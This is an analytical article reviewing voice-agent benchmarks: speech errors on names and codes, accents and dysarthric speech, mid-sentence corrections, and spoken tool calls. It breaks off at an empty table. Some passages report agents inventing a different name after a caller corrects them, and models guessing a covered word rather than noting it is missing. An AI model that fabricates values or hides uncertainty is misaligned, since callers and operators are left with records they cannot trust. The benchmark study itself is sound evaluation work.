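The public leaderboard has one cascade, with GPT-4.1 as its text model. GPT-4.1 also did the tasks by text, so comparing the two scores comes close to isolating the effect of speech. The score falls from 76% by text to 29% by voice in retail, from 34% to 17% in telecom, and only from 53% to 48% in airline tasks. Retail calls depend heavily on names, email addresses and order numbers, so it makes sense that transcription errors do the most harm there. Some of the loss may also come from interruptions and slow replies.

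The two Grok models' results suggest that reasoning improves performance. Grok Voice Fast 1.0 scored 38% and the reasoning version 67%, with telecom rising from 40% to 74% and retail from 39% to 62%. xAI may also have improved the model's speech recognition, but that alone would be unlikely to help most in telecom, where GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 by 56 points without audio.

Wang and colleagues tested a design in which a small model listens and talks while a larger one reasons and calls tools in the background. Software called Jarvis connects the two and tracks what the caller currently wants. When Jarvis replaced an older coordination program, with both models unchanged, the number of completed tasks rose from 29 to 192 of 278. With two other listening models, the number rose much less, from 29 to 38 and from 2 to 33. How the system handles a request after hearing it clearly matters, but Jarvis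 couldn't make up for every listening model.

Those results also show a weakness in the scoring. With each of two listening models, the older program completed 23 airline and 6 retail tasks, none of which required a change to the database. An agent that keeps talking and changes nothing can apparently pass 23 of the 50 airline tasks, or 46%, presumably because the right response is often to refuse. That is more than any of the three original voice agents passed in realistic airline calls, and it may explain why the cascade seemed to lose so little there.

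Reasoning also takes time, and callers notice silence. In *EVA-Bench*, the three most accurate cascades took more than five seconds on average for turns with a tool call. Two faster ones took less than 2.7 seconds but were less accurate. Moving the reasoning to the background avoids the silence, but the caller may then correct an order number while the larger model is still working with the old one. Before carrying out a plan, Jarvis checks whether the conversation has changed since the plan was made. If it has, the model has to plan again. Wang and colleagues point out that benchmark callers rarely change a request mid-task, so τ-Voice hardly tests this.

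### Who bears the errors

An average success rate can hide poor performance for one group of callers. xAI's original agent completed 48% of the clean retail tasks but only 30% of those with accented callers. If one caller in ten had such an accent, the overall rate would fall only from 48% to about 46%, and a company that watched the overall rate would probably not notice that these callers had to spell their names repeatedly and then phone again.

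In *EVA-Bench*, a French accent lowered task completion by 10 points on average for cascades, and by 17 for the worst one. With café noise added, the average loss was 19 points. The three models that take in and produce speech directly showed no significant loss of accuracy from the accent. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5, did lose 11 points from accents in τ-Voice.

These results don't necessarily conflict. *EVA-Bench* includes only one accent, and it criticizes τ-Voice for using callers who differ in more than accent. The Bengali speaker, for instance, also sounds far from the phone, and the Senegalese speaker is hurried and annoyed. Some of the loss that Ray and colleagues attribute to accents may come from distance or mood. But the French accent in *EVA-Bench* also came with a different voice, so neither test isolates accent completely.

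In cascades, the damage seems to come mainly from misheard names and codes. Across the seven cascades in *EVA-Bench*, accuracy on these details had a correlation of 0.93 with task completion. Systems that got fewer than 70% of the details right completed 37% of their tasks, while the others completed 60%. However, seven systems is a small sample, and those with better speech recognition may also have had better language models.

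People with speech impairments have even more trouble being understood. Dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech, can result from conditions such as Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and stroke. Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, tested 25 systems on recordings of people with such conditions. The best had a word error rate of 13.4%, or about one error every eight words. Error rates rose sharply with severity, most steeply for speakers with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome.

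Moure and colleagues gave ten models the speaker's diagnosis and, in some tests, clinicians' ratings of the person's speech. This information made almost no difference to the transcripts or made them worse, except with one model that had needed clearer instructions to transcribe at all. In follow-up tests on two of the models, another person's clinical details worked no worse than the speaker's own.

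After Moure and colleagues trained one model on recordings of dysarthric speech, its error rate on speakers outside the training data fell from 13.9% to 6.7%. Adding clinical details lowered it only to 6.6%. Better training data could therefore halve the errors without asking callers to disclose a diagnosis.

Moure and colleagues measured transcription, so their results don't show how many of these speakers would get through a customer-service call. But a caller fails authentication if the agent can't take down their name, and asking them again to spell it is unlikely to help. A company could let such callers identify themselves on a keypad or through a link in a text message. Some of the conditions that cause dysarthria also affect the hands, so these callers also need a quick way to reach a person.

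## Names, addresses and codes taken down by voice

The agents that Ray and colleagues tested on customer-service calls often took down names and email addresses wrongly, even when they asked for the spelling. In *Tau-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) isolated this task to find out where the errors arise. In each of the 200 tasks in their benchmark, τ-Elicitation, the agent calls a customer back about a record with a missing field, asks for the value and submits it once. The value must match the correct one exactly. A text agent got all 200 right, while four voice configurations got 14% to 41% right in all three sound environments tested.

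The environments are an ordinary call, a noisy one with dropouts and muffled speech, and one in which the caller interrupts, says "mm-hmm" and restarts sentences. GPT-5.5 plays the caller through a speech synthesiser. It never volunteers information, but spells accurately when asked and corrects any mistake the agent reads back.

### From first hearing to final record

Suppose an agent asks a caller for her surname, Pavey, and hears "Davey". It must decide whether to check. If it reads the name back or asks her to spell it, she will say that it starts with a P. The agent still has to update the record and submit the corrected name.

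Ray and Barres give figures for these steps when three agents decided for themselves what to check: OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 at its highest reasoning setting, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0. The table shows their percentages as counts out of 100 values. Some columns don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Out of 100 values | GPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
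| Right at the first attempt | 31 | 35 | 58 |
| Wrong, not checked | 23 | 23 | 3 |
| Wrong, checked, still wrong at the end | 33 | 26 | 30 |
| Wrong, checked, then corrected | 12 | 15 | 9 |

GPT and Gemini checked about two thirds of the values they got wrong, but also half of those they got right, so their checks were only weakly targeted at errors. Grok checked nearly every value, right or wrong, but corrected only 24% of the errors it checked, compared with 27% for GPT and 37% for Gemini. Grok's lead therefore comes from getting more values right before any check.

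For all three agents, most of the uncorrected errors were in values that had been checked. The agents often kept the wrong value or made up a new one. In the invented call, the agent might answer "Thank you, Ms Davey" or settle on "Bailey".

Two reviewers examined 90 failed calls and blamed the agent for 81 and the simulated caller for two. They attributed 42 of the agent's failures to mishearing, 16 to faulty logic, six to misjudging when the caller was speaking and two to making things up. They couldn't agree on the cause of the other 15.

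### What reading back and spelling achieve

Among 347 values that the agents first took down wrongly, the share that ended up correct depended on what the agent did next:

| Repair steps | Correct at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Spelling only | 24% |
| Read-back only | 26% |
| Both | 35% |

The agents chose when to use each step, so the groups differ in other ways, and the figures don't show that doing both makes a correction three and a half times as likely. Gemini was the best at repairs, and if it also combined the two steps more often than the others, its skill would account for part of the 35%. But agents may do both mainly for long or strange values, which are harder to get right, and in that case the table understates the benefit. One step can also lead to the other, as when a caller rejects a read-back and the agent then asks for the spelling.

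Ray and Barres have better evidence on a whole protocol because they ran the same tasks with two sets of instructions. The default prompt requires the record to be exactly right and recommends checking letter by letter when the agent is unsure, but lets it decide. Under the stricter prompt, the agent must ask for the value, have it spelled out or read it back, confirm it, correct it if necessary, and only then submit it.

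| Correct in all three environments | Agent decides | Prescribed protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 41% | 54% |
| GPT, highest reasoning | 20% | 39% |
| GPT, minimal reasoning | 15% | 46% |
| Gemini | 14% | 37% |

The unrounded gains ranged from 14 to 31 points, and calls took 21 to 28 seconds longer. Extra reasoning could not replace the protocol. It raised GPT's score by five points when the agent decided for itself, but lowered it by seven when the agent followed the protocol.

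In ordinary calls, the protocol cut the share of wrong records from about 46% to 21%, averaged over all systems. Since it takes 25 extra seconds, the rule from the first section makes it worthwhile if a wrong record wastes more than about 100 seconds of somebody's time. A parcel sent to the wrong address wastes far more than that, but a misspelled name on a restaurant's waiting list may not.

Even with the protocol, an agent may take down a value correctly in one call and wrongly in the next. Ray and Barres ran GPT at its highest setting through the same ordinary calls three times. It scored between 74.5% and 77% each time, but only 103 of the 200 tasks (52%) succeeded in all three runs. When noisy calls and calls with interruptions replaced two of those runs, 77 tasks (39%) succeeded every time.

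OpenAI's guide for GPT-Realtime-2 recommends a similar protocol. The agent should collect one value at a time and ask the caller to spell out email addresses. If the caller changes 8-3-5-2-1 to 8-3-5-7-1, the agent should read all five digits again. An agent that only says "got it" may have kept the old number.

The agent can also make mistakes when it reads details back aloud. OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026) warns that voice models can blur or merge digits unless the prompt tells them to say each one separately. In the guide's before-and-after example, the number has two 1s in a row without this instruction and three with it. The guide doesn't mention the difference, which shows how easily people miss such differences.

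Developers can also enforce part of the protocol outside the agent. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* makes the developer's application responsible for checking required confirmations before an action. An application that refuses unconfirmed values would have stopped the 23 in 100 that GPT and Gemini got wrong and never checked. It would be less effective against errors that remain after a check, since an agent can ask for confirmation and then misunderstand the answer.

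### Why dates are easier than medications

The kind of value made a large difference. These figures combine the results of three agents, each deciding for itself what to check.

| Value | Correct in all three environments |
|---|---|
| Dates | 60% |
| Phone numbers | 47% |
| Times | 43% |
| People's names | 30% |
| Codes | 25% |
| Properties | 18% |
| Postal addresses | 10% |
| Email addresses | 8% |
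| Coined names | 3% |
| Medications | 2% |

Dates and phone numbers follow strict formats. There are twelve months, each with at most 31 days, so an agent that hears "June fortieth" can tell that something is wrong. A phone number is longer, but it has a known length and each digit has only ten possible values. But a coined name can be any string of sounds, and the agent is unlikely to have encountered it before.

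Medication names come from RxNorm, a standard catalogue of drugs, and an agent that could see the catalogue would in principle only have to pick the right entry. Ray and Barres didn't show it to the agent, so the agent had to work out the name from sound and memory.

Spelling a name aloud only partly helps, because many letters sound alike. *Error Detection and Recovery in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Filisko and Seneff, 2004) lists B, C, D, E, G, P, T, V and Z as letters that speech recognisers are known to confuse with one another, so Ms Pavey's P could be misheard as a D again when she spells her name. Phrases such as "P as in Papa" avoid this, but people don't always use them unprompted. The simulated caller in *EVA-Bench* uses them only after the agent has misheard a detail once.

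Recordings of real people show a similar pattern. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 speech recognition systems on 300 workplace messages dictated by 85 people. The systems recovered 94% of numbers, dates, amounts and similar values, but the typical system recovered only 63% of email addresses and 55% of postal addresses. These errors arose in transcription alone, since the systems couldn't ask the speakers anything.

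Baumgartner and colleagues also found that word error rate was a poor guide to how well a system recovered exact values. The system with the lowest rate, 4.3%, ranked twelfth of 19 on that measure. A language model judged whether each transcript preserved the value, and human reviewers who checked 200 of its decisions agreed with all of them. The researchers work for Besimple AI, which funded the study.

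A list of possible values can help an agent correct speech recognition errors. In a test with synthetic speech, Filisko and Seneff had a simulated caller say and spell the names of 97 cities that had caused trouble in real calls to Mercury, MIT's flight-booking system. Their program compared the letters with cities already mentioned in the call and then with about 17,000 place names, so it could correct "T-E-N-V-E-R" to Denver. It identified 86 of the 97 cities, but only five of 13 when it found no match in either list. The technology was far older than that used by τ-Elicitation's agents, and the comparison is loose, but the result suggests that a pharmacy's agent should be able to search a drug catalogue.

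Matching against a list can also replace a value that isn't on the list with one that is. Filisko and Seneff's follow-up, *Developing City Name Acquisition Strategies in Spoken Dialogue Systems Via User Simulation*, describes a call from someone who wanted to fly to Dominica, which wasn't on Mercury's list. The system offered flights to Seattle, then Toronto, then Kingston. Such a substitution could be dangerous with drug names, so the agent should confirm the entry it found, not only the letters it heard.

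### Voices the agent understands badly

All the agents in τ-Elicitation checked more when values were hard or unfamiliar. Only Grok checked more when there was noise, and no agent checked more for the caller voice it understood worst.

In ordinary calls with five caller voices, the gap between an agent's best and worst voice was 28 points for Gemini, 27 for GPT and 15 for Grok. Some of this is chance. If the 200 calls were spread evenly, each voice had about 40, and a gap of 15 to 20 points would be unsurprising even if the agent understood all five equally well. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Ray and Barres found evidence of real differences between voices only for Gemini. But when they pooled the systems, one voice, Mildred, did significantly better than three of the other four.

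When a caller mispronounced a particular value, the agents asked for the spelling more often and calls took 26 seconds longer, while the success rate barely changed. Agents seem to notice a strange word more readily than their own trouble understanding a speaker, so a caller whose accent they understand badly gets no more checking than anyone else, even though she needs it most.

### Several values in one call

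Most calls require more than one value, and a single wrong one can spoil the result. If an agent gets each value right 77% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets both values right in 59% of two-field calls and all three right in 46% of three-field calls. In a smaller experiment with two- and three-field calls, Ray and Barres found that 53% of three-field calls were entirely correct, although the agents got 75% of the individual values right.

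The result is better than it would be if errors were independent, probably because they cluster. An agent that understands a caller well tends to get all her details right, while one that doesn't may get several wrong, and a call with several errors still counts as one failed call. A shared cause of errors therefore slightly reduces the number of failed calls here, whereas in Portland it made the Echo's confirmation nearly useless.

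*VoiceCodeBench* shows the same pattern with longer messages. The recognisers got about 84% of individual values right whether a message contained three or eight. They got every value right in 64% of messages with three values and 41% of those with seven or eight. If errors were independent, the figure for seven or eight values would have been about 29%.

Ray and Barres then had the software check each field before the agent moved on, and let the agent retry after an error. All agents in this comparison followed the set protocol.

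| Workflow | Whole call correct | Individual values correct |
|---|---|---|
| Submit everything at the end | 64% | 78% |
| Validate each field and retry | 82% | 86% |

The experiment combined validation and retries, so it doesn't show what either would do alone. The gain may also be hard to reproduce in a real service, because the benchmark has the correct answer for every field, while a company asking for a missing address does not. If the house number is misheard as 50, the company can check that 50 Oak Street exists, but it would then accept the wrong house. The method should work better for order numbers and other details the company already has on file.

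### Callers who don't cooperate

The real callers to Mercury were much less cooperative than the simulated one in τ-Elicitation. Mercury didn't confirm every detail, because Filisko and Seneff expected that to annoy callers and discourage them from using the system. It mentioned in passing what it had understood, as in "Okay, from Boston to Austin". If the caller repeated or changed a city in two consecutive turns, Mercury treated this as a sign of trouble and asked the caller to enter the name on the telephone keypad. This can reveal errors that asking an agent how sure it is would miss, since a caller may keep repeating "Austin" even when the system has high confidence in "Boston".

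The system asked callers 172 times to enter a city or airport on the keypad. They tried in 88 cases, waited for the system to time out in 50, and hung up in 34. Only 61 of the requests (35%) produced a valid city or airport. Callers had less trouble entering a date as four digits.

τ-Elicitation measures none of this resistance, and its caller, like the one in τ-Voice, can't mishear the agent. Ms Pavey might say "yes" to "Davey" on a bad line, whereas the simulated caller would see the D. Between 2% and 4% of the agents' utterances had a clear speech defect, such as a missing or mispronounced word, and these had no effect on the scores. For real callers, the success rates may therefore be too high.

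All the calls were in English, with one simulated caller and one main run in each environment. Ray and Barres describe the experiment with several fields as formative. They tested none of the newest voice agents, such as GPT-Live-1. Ray works for Sierra, the company behind τ-Voice, and Barres for Mercor, which supplies experts and data for training and testing AI models. Both companies supported the work. Sierra in particular could benefit from a finding that voice models need a carefully designed protocol around them, although the scoring simply compares each result with the correct value.

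Filisko and Seneff also tried spoken spelling with real callers to a weather line for four days. It sometimes worked, but many callers ignored the request to spell and repeated their previous sentence. The researchers then ran the ordinary recogniser alongside the spelling one, so the system could use either kind of answer. In simulated flight calls with this arrangement, a caller who ignored spelling requests succeeded in 32 of 50 calls, and a caller who complied succeeded in 31.

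For cities in Mercury's vocabulary, the system did just as well when it never asked for spelling, succeeding in 33 of 50 calls. For cities outside its vocabulary, 30 of 50 calls succeeded, and none could have without spelling. Asking callers to spell is therefore most useful for names outside the system's vocabulary, as long as the system can still handle callers who just say the name again.

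## Spoken requests turned into tool calls

Someone speaking a request may change a detail partway through. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six voice agents acted on the new value, using recordings of people who, for example, ask for one destination and then say "actually" and name another. GPT-Realtime did best, but it completed fewer than 59% of the requests that contained such a correction.

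### How an agent decides that the user has finished

An agent that waits for the whole request has to judge when the user has finished. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, a guide for developers, describes two ways to do this. The default method detects silence, with half a second ending the user's turn in the sample settings. The other uses a classifier that estimates from the words whether the user is done. If the user trails off with "uhhm", the classifier gives them more time, though according to OpenAI's *Client Secrets* this can delay replies.

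Suppose a user says "Book me a flight to New York", stops for 0.7 seconds and adds "actually, Boston". With the half-second setting, the following happens:

1. The silence ends the turn while the user is still thinking.
2. The agent writes a booking call with New York as the destination.
3. The correction arrives as a new turn.
4. The agent has to cancel the first booking, if it still can, and make another.

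The classifier may not help here, because "Book me a flight to New York" is a complete sentence. It should do better with the unfinished "Book me a flight to, uhm". A longer silence setting would catch the correction, but it would make everyone else wait longer for every reply.

How long an agent should wait for corrections before acting on a spoken request depends on the action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting an extra half-second catches two corrections per 100 requests. The added waiting totals 50 seconds. If a wrong booking takes two minutes to cancel, catching both corrections saves 240 seconds. If the agent only has to repeat a two-second search, catching them saves four seconds. An agent could therefore search for flights early but wait longer before booking one.

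### Corrections in real recordings

Ray and colleagues' customer-service test used synthetic voices, whereas Lin and colleagues recorded 12 people, some with Korean or Russian accents. The speakers received a scenario and made the request in their own words, speaking mostly into the built-in microphones of ordinary devices. The 100 recordings cover travel, finance, housing and online shopping. To fulfil a request, an agent must make one or more calls to simulated services that respond instantly.

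Lin and colleagues labelled five kinds of disfluency:

- fillers, such as "um"
- pauses in the middle of a sentence
- hesitations, which combine fillers and repeated words
- false starts, in which the speaker abandons one request for another
- self-corrections, in which the speaker changes a value such as a date

An agent passes if it makes exactly the expected calls with the right arguments. The table's last column shows the average time from the end of the request to the useful part of the reply.

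| System | All requests passed | Self-corrections passed | Calls a tool before the user finishes | Time to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 10 of 17 | 11% | 6.9 s |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 6 of 17 | 17% | 4.3 s |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 8 of 17 | 18% | 7.3 s |
| Cascade | 45% | 3 of 17 | – | 10.1 s |
| Grok | 43% | 5 of 17 | 42% | 6.7 s |
| Ultravox | 41% | 6 of 17 | 23% | 8.4 s |

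Lin and colleagues mention 21 scenarios with self-corrections, but every percentage they published corresponds to a whole number out of 17. With so few recordings, GPT-Realtime's lead over Gemini Live 2.5 is only two requests.

Averaged over the six systems, self-corrections had the lowest pass rate, at 37%, followed by pauses at 44%. The other three kinds were between 50% and 58%. Self-corrections were especially hard for the cascade, whose pass rate fell from 45% overall to 18%. But they don't seem to have been especially hard for GPT-Realtime, which passed 59% of them and 60% of all requests. The subject of the request made a much larger difference for GPT-Realtime, which passed 96% of the finance requests and 31% of those about housing.

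### How the old value survives

In one recording, the user changed the destination from Rome to Milan and the date from June 1 to June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for flights to Rome, calling the tool 2.27 seconds before the user finished speaking.

The cascade also searched for Rome, although it made its first call 1.79 seconds after the user finished. According to Lin and colleagues, the speech recogniser had finalised its transcript before the correction came, so the text model never received "Milan". Delaying the tool call doesn't help if an earlier stage has already stopped taking input. The cascade started talking before the user had finished in 33% of its replies, which suggests that its turn detection often cut people off.

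An early call is harmful only if it comes before the correction. Ultravox made its first call 0.18 seconds before the user stopped speaking and still got full marks for its arguments, as did Gemini Live 2.5. Lin and colleagues write that only GPT-Realtime applied both corrections, but their table contradicts this. Only GPT-Realtime also gave a correct spoken reply. Ultravox had interrupted with a promise to update the user's passport number.

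Acting quickly helps when users don't change their minds. One user clearly asked for a currency conversion, a change to an automatic payment and a list of card benefits in a single request. Gemini Live 3.1 finished in 3.9 seconds and GPT-Realtime in 9.2, both without a mistake. However, Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken response to 22 of the 100 recordings, and in 86% of those cases it had called tools. A user who hears nothing will probably repeat the request, and the agent may then carry it out twice.

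Under the test's scoring, an agent that searches for Rome and then for Milan would apparently fail for making one call too many, even though the extra search did no harm. GPT-4o judged the arguments and was told to accept numbers within 5% of the right one. That is reasonable for a rent limit, but if GPT-4o took it literally, it would accept 104 Oak Street in place of 100 Oak Street. Each recording ends with 30 seconds of room noise, so an agent that asks "Rome or Milan?" gets no answer, and the test can't show whether asking would have helped.

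### Waiting for the whole request

In *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) built an agent that talks while it prepares a tool call. When a small speech model detects that a request needs a tool, it says something like "Let me pull that up". Saying this takes about a second, which gives the recogniser time to complete the transcript. A larger text model then uses the transcript to make the call.

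This agent's pass rate on Lin and colleagues' recordings was 48%, compared with 61% for GPT-Realtime. It often spoke during the user's pauses, with phrases such as "Okay, I am here". This is rude but does less harm than acting on half a request, and because the agent kept listening, its tool call usually still reflected the whole request.

Hu and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, which receives the entire recording before it responds and so can't call a tool too early. It passed 65%. The other 35% must have failed for other reasons, most likely wrong argument values, since the model scored 97% for choosing tools but 72.5% for filling in their arguments. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports a similar gap for another speech model on the same recordings.

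Training can also teach a model to use the corrected value. *Duopra* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) treated the user's last correction as final. During one stage of training, the model lost 0.6 points for each outdated value it used and gained only 0.1 for acting within three seconds of the end of a request, so speed could never make up for an outdated value. The model passed 26% of the requests in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* after learning from example conversations, and 47.7% at the end of training. But it is unclear how much the penalty contributed, because the training also rewarded completing tasks, reporting truthfully and asking necessary questions, and the score covers all requests, not just those with corrections.

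Chen and colleagues started with a system whose speech model could hand requests to a second model that had tools. The speech model did so in only 11% of sessions, and the system's pass rate was 4.7%. Even a perfect second model could not have raised the pass rate above 11%, because it never received the other requests. After training, the pass rate with the same second model was 44.7%.

Models also struggle with corrections when no tools are involved. On Audio MultiChallenge, a test of spoken conversation, Scale Labs found that models passed an average of 18% of the tasks in which speakers changed something they had said earlier in the same sentence or in a previous turn. Handling these changes was the hardest skill in the test.

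### Dictating long tasks to a computer

Someone who dictates a task to a computer-use agent may talk for two minutes and mention a dozen filenames, numbers and conditions. In *Talk2Agent*, Chiba, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much of such a task speech recognition preserves. They took 60 command-line tasks from the WildClawBench benchmark and 351 tasks from OSWorld, in which an agent works with ordinary desktop programs. GPT-5.4 rewrote the instructions to be spoken aloud, for instance by turning lists into sentences. Ten people recorded each command-line task and five recorded each OSWorld task, producing almost 32 hours of speech.

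For the command-line tasks, Chiba and colleagues had a speech synthesiser read each task instead of using these human recordings, because ten recordings per task would have made the experiment ten times as expensive. A recogniser transcribed the speech, and the same agent, GPT-5.6-Luna, attempted each task three times.

| Command-line tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Original text | 40.75% |
| Text rewritten for speaking | 36.39% |
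| Synthetic speech, Parakeet recogniser | 24.20% |
| Synthetic speech, Gemini as recogniser | 40.84% |

With Parakeet, scores were about 16.5 points lower for speech than for the original text. About four of those points seem to come from the rewriting and the other 12 from the transcription, although the averages varied by up to three or four points between rounds. With Gemini, speech scored as well as the original text and slightly better than the rewritten text that the synthesiser read out. This may be luck, or Gemini may have turned words such as "slash" and "dot" back into the symbols the agent needed.

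On OSWorld, where the agent worked from human recordings, speech lowered the score less. An agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 61.76% from text and between about 55% and 59% from speech, depending on the recogniser. With Parakeet it scored 56.26%, 5.5 points lower than from text. Failures such as misreading the screen also occur with typed instructions, so they don't explain the gap.

Instruction length probably explains much of the difference between the two sets. The typical recording lasted 114 seconds for a command-line task and 12 seconds for an OSWorld task, and a longer command gives the recogniser more chances to get something important wrong. But the two sets also used different agents and graders, and only the OSWorld agent received human speech, so length may not be the only reason.

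Chiba and colleagues acknowledge that people may not dictate this way. Someone who wants to change a file is more likely to say "the budget I opened yesterday" than to read out its full path. The recogniser would then have fewer hard words to transcribe, but the agent would have to work out which file the user means.

### Why word error rate predicts so little

Across 500 combinations of task and input method, lower word error rates correlated only weakly with higher agent scores (0.220), accounting for about 5% of the variation. As in the Oak Street example, this is because word error rate counts every word equally.

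Chiba and colleagues therefore split each task's instructions into the smallest parts that its grader scores separately, 549 across all tasks. A language model judged whether the transcript preserved each part. They then used the grader's formula to calculate how many points an ideal agent could still earn.

Suppose a user says "Please total the sales and save them as June report." The grader opens a file called "June report", gives 40 points if it exists and another 60 if the total is right. Here are three transcripts with one wrong word each:

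| Recogniser's mistake | Word error rate | Instructions kept | Points still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please" becomes "peas" | 10% | 2 of 2 | 100 |
| "sales" becomes "scales" | 10% | 1 of 2 | 40 |
| "June" becomes "Jane" | 10% | 1 of 2 | 0 |

In the last case, the agent calculates the right total but saves it under the wrong name, so the grader finds nothing to score. Counting the surviving instructions doesn't distinguish this mistake from the one about sales, but the grader's formula does. In Chiba and colleagues' data, the count correlated with the agent's score at 0.349, and using the grader's formula raised the correlation to 0.466.

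That still accounts for only about 22% of the variation. Agents make their own mistakes, and they also fix some of the recogniser's. An agent that finds a "sales" column in the spreadsheet can guess that "scales" was meant to be "sales". The choice of measure matters less when a company only wants to pick a recogniser. When Chiba and colleagues averaged the scores for each of the ten input methods, one of the older measures of transcript quality did about as well as the new ones.

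Chiba and colleagues had GPT-5.4 correct Parakeet's transcripts using the files in the agent's workspace. Over 50 tasks, this tripled the predicted score, from 8% to 23%, but the agent's actual score stayed at about 22.7%. They think that random variation in the agent's work hid the improvement. Another possibility is that the agent could see the same files and had already worked out many of the garbled names.

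The repair seemed to help with the 15 tasks that had the most relevant material in the workspace, where the actual score rose from 41% to 52%. If these figures come from the same runs as the overall result, the average score on the other 35 tasks fell by about five points. In that case, it may be better to repair transcripts only when the workspace contains the names in question.

### Two answers about noise

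In *BFCL Audio*, researchers from Salesforce and Berkeley turned an established text benchmark for tool calls into speech. They rewrote the requests to sound like conversation, with fillers, restarts and names spelled aloud, and used several speech synthesisers to record them. Cascades, which transcribe speech before passing the text to a language model, typically scored 10% to 20% lower than with the original text, mainly because they got dictated names and similar details wrong. Scores fell even more for models that processed the audio directly.

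In one task from Salesforce's benchmark, the user wants to move a file called "final_report.pdf". The transcript has "final report.pdf", with a space, so the agent tries to move a file that doesn't exist. Salesforce wanted the agent to ask for the exact filename first. Unlike *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, this benchmark has a simulated user who answers questions about spelling and exact values, and the agent loses no points for asking. But here the agent could also have found the right name without asking, by listing the files in the folder.

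A version of *BFCL Audio* presented at the 2026 ICML conference has about 6,200 tasks and adds realistic noise and accents. Noise made every system noticeably worse, and even the best one lost about 10%.

*From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also tested models on synthesised speech versions of existing text benchmarks, but found smaller losses. On a set of 313 requests, three models scored only 1.8 to 4.8 points lower with speech than with text. One of them, Qwen3-Omni, lost only slightly more as background noise increased.

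The designs of the two studies largely explain the difference. Laskar and colleagues didn't change the wording of the requests, so their models didn't have to piece together a name from "um", a restart and a string of letters. They also scored more leniently, giving partial credit for text values that meant roughly the same as the right one. "Final report.pdf" would probably earn most of the credit. In the longer *BFCL Audio* tasks, the grader checks the state of the simulated computer at the end, so the task fails if the file wasn't moved.

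Laskar and colleagues tested the effect of noise on only one model, and the noise was mild in practice. With the clearest synthetic voices, a speech recogniser got 3.4% of words wrong without noise and 4.3% at the loudest noise level. With the other voices, noise raised the error rate somewhat, but the rate was no higher at the loudest level than at the quietest. The results therefore show that one model handled mild noise, and they don't contradict the finding that harsher conditions hurt every system.

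Laskar and colleagues had a written version of each spoken request, so they could pick out the cases in which a model succeeded with text and failed with speech. The most common error was a wrong value in an otherwise correct call, which made up 57% of these cases for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 54% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 40% for Qwen3-Omni. In another 26% to 37%, the model made the wrong decision about whether to use a tool.

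A separate set of 300 requests tested whether the models could tell when to call a tool and when to answer directly or ask for more information. Qwen3-Omni recognised 93% of the requests that needed a tool but only 44% of those that didn't. GPT-Realtime-1.5 recognised 85% and 73%, respectively.

Vague wording lowered scores far more than speech did. When Laskar and colleagues made the written requests more ambiguous, scores fell by 15 to 25 points. They presumably still counted only the original tool call as correct, in which case a model that asked what the user meant would also have failed. Even so, a company may gain more by teaching its agent to handle incomplete requests than by switching to a better speech recogniser.

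### Languages other than English

In *VoiceAgentBench*, Jain, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tested agents in English, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam. They wrote English requests about everyday situations in India, had language models translate them, and converted everything to synthetic speech, which gave them 6,134 spoken requests. The tools were the same in every language, so an agent that books a cab for an English speaker should be able to book one for a Tamil speaker.

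The best cascade filled in 60.6% of the tool arguments correctly in English, averaged over several kinds of task. Models that take in sound directly scored lower in English, and their scores fell more sharply in the Indian languages. A cascade can combine a recogniser made for Hindi with a text model that works well in Hindi, while a direct model must itself be trained to handle spoken Hindi.

Some of the drop may come from the voices rather than the language, because Jain and colleagues used one speech synthesiser for English and another for the Indian languages. Translated requests may also be tidier than real ones, since many people in India mix English words into their sentences.

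All the models also had trouble with tasks in which one call depends on the result of another. To book a cab, for example, an agent may first have to look up where the user is. If it skips that step or gets it wrong, the cab goes to the wrong pickup point, even if the agent heard the destination correctly.

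## Recordings with missing or unclear words

When a car horn drowns out the number in "send a package to fifteen Oak Street", the agent has to ask for it, unless it can find the number in an address book or a camera image. But it will only ask if it detects that the number is missing. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pardon?*, used noise to cover decisive words in recordings and tested whether seven audio-native models detected the gaps. Most of the models usually showed no sign of doing so.

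### Whether models notice a gap

In one recording, a speaker says "I really like Miami, which city do you like the most?" and a second speaker names Boston. The model also gets a typed question asking which city the second speaker likes most. Huang and colleagues made two damaged copies of each recording. Here, one copy has white noise over a "you" that doesn't affect the answer, and the other has it over "Boston", so even a person couldn't work out the answer. Huang and colleagues print the replies of four models, all of which answered Boston for the original and for the copy with noise over "you". When the noise covered "Boston", the models answered Miami, Michigan, Paris and London.

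The score combines two measures:

- Competence, C, is the share of correct answers for the original and the harmless copy. A model that asks for a repetition here gets no credit, so C also penalises over-asking.
- Repair, R, is the average mark when the answer is covered. A model gets 1 for recognising that decisive information is missing, 0.5 for a general refusal such as "I don't know", and 0 for a guess.

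The EAR score (evaluability awareness and repair) is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CR / (C + R). For Gemini 2.5 it works out as follows:

- short dialogues: 2 × 99.5 × 63.0 / (99.5 + 63.0) = 77.2
- longer recordings with harder acoustics: 2 × 65.7 × 11.2 / (65.7 + 11.2) = 19.1

An ordinary average would give 81 and 38. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number, so a model can't make up for guessing by answering the easy questions well.

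| Model | Short: C | Short: R | Short: EAR | Longer: C | Longer: R | Longer: EAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
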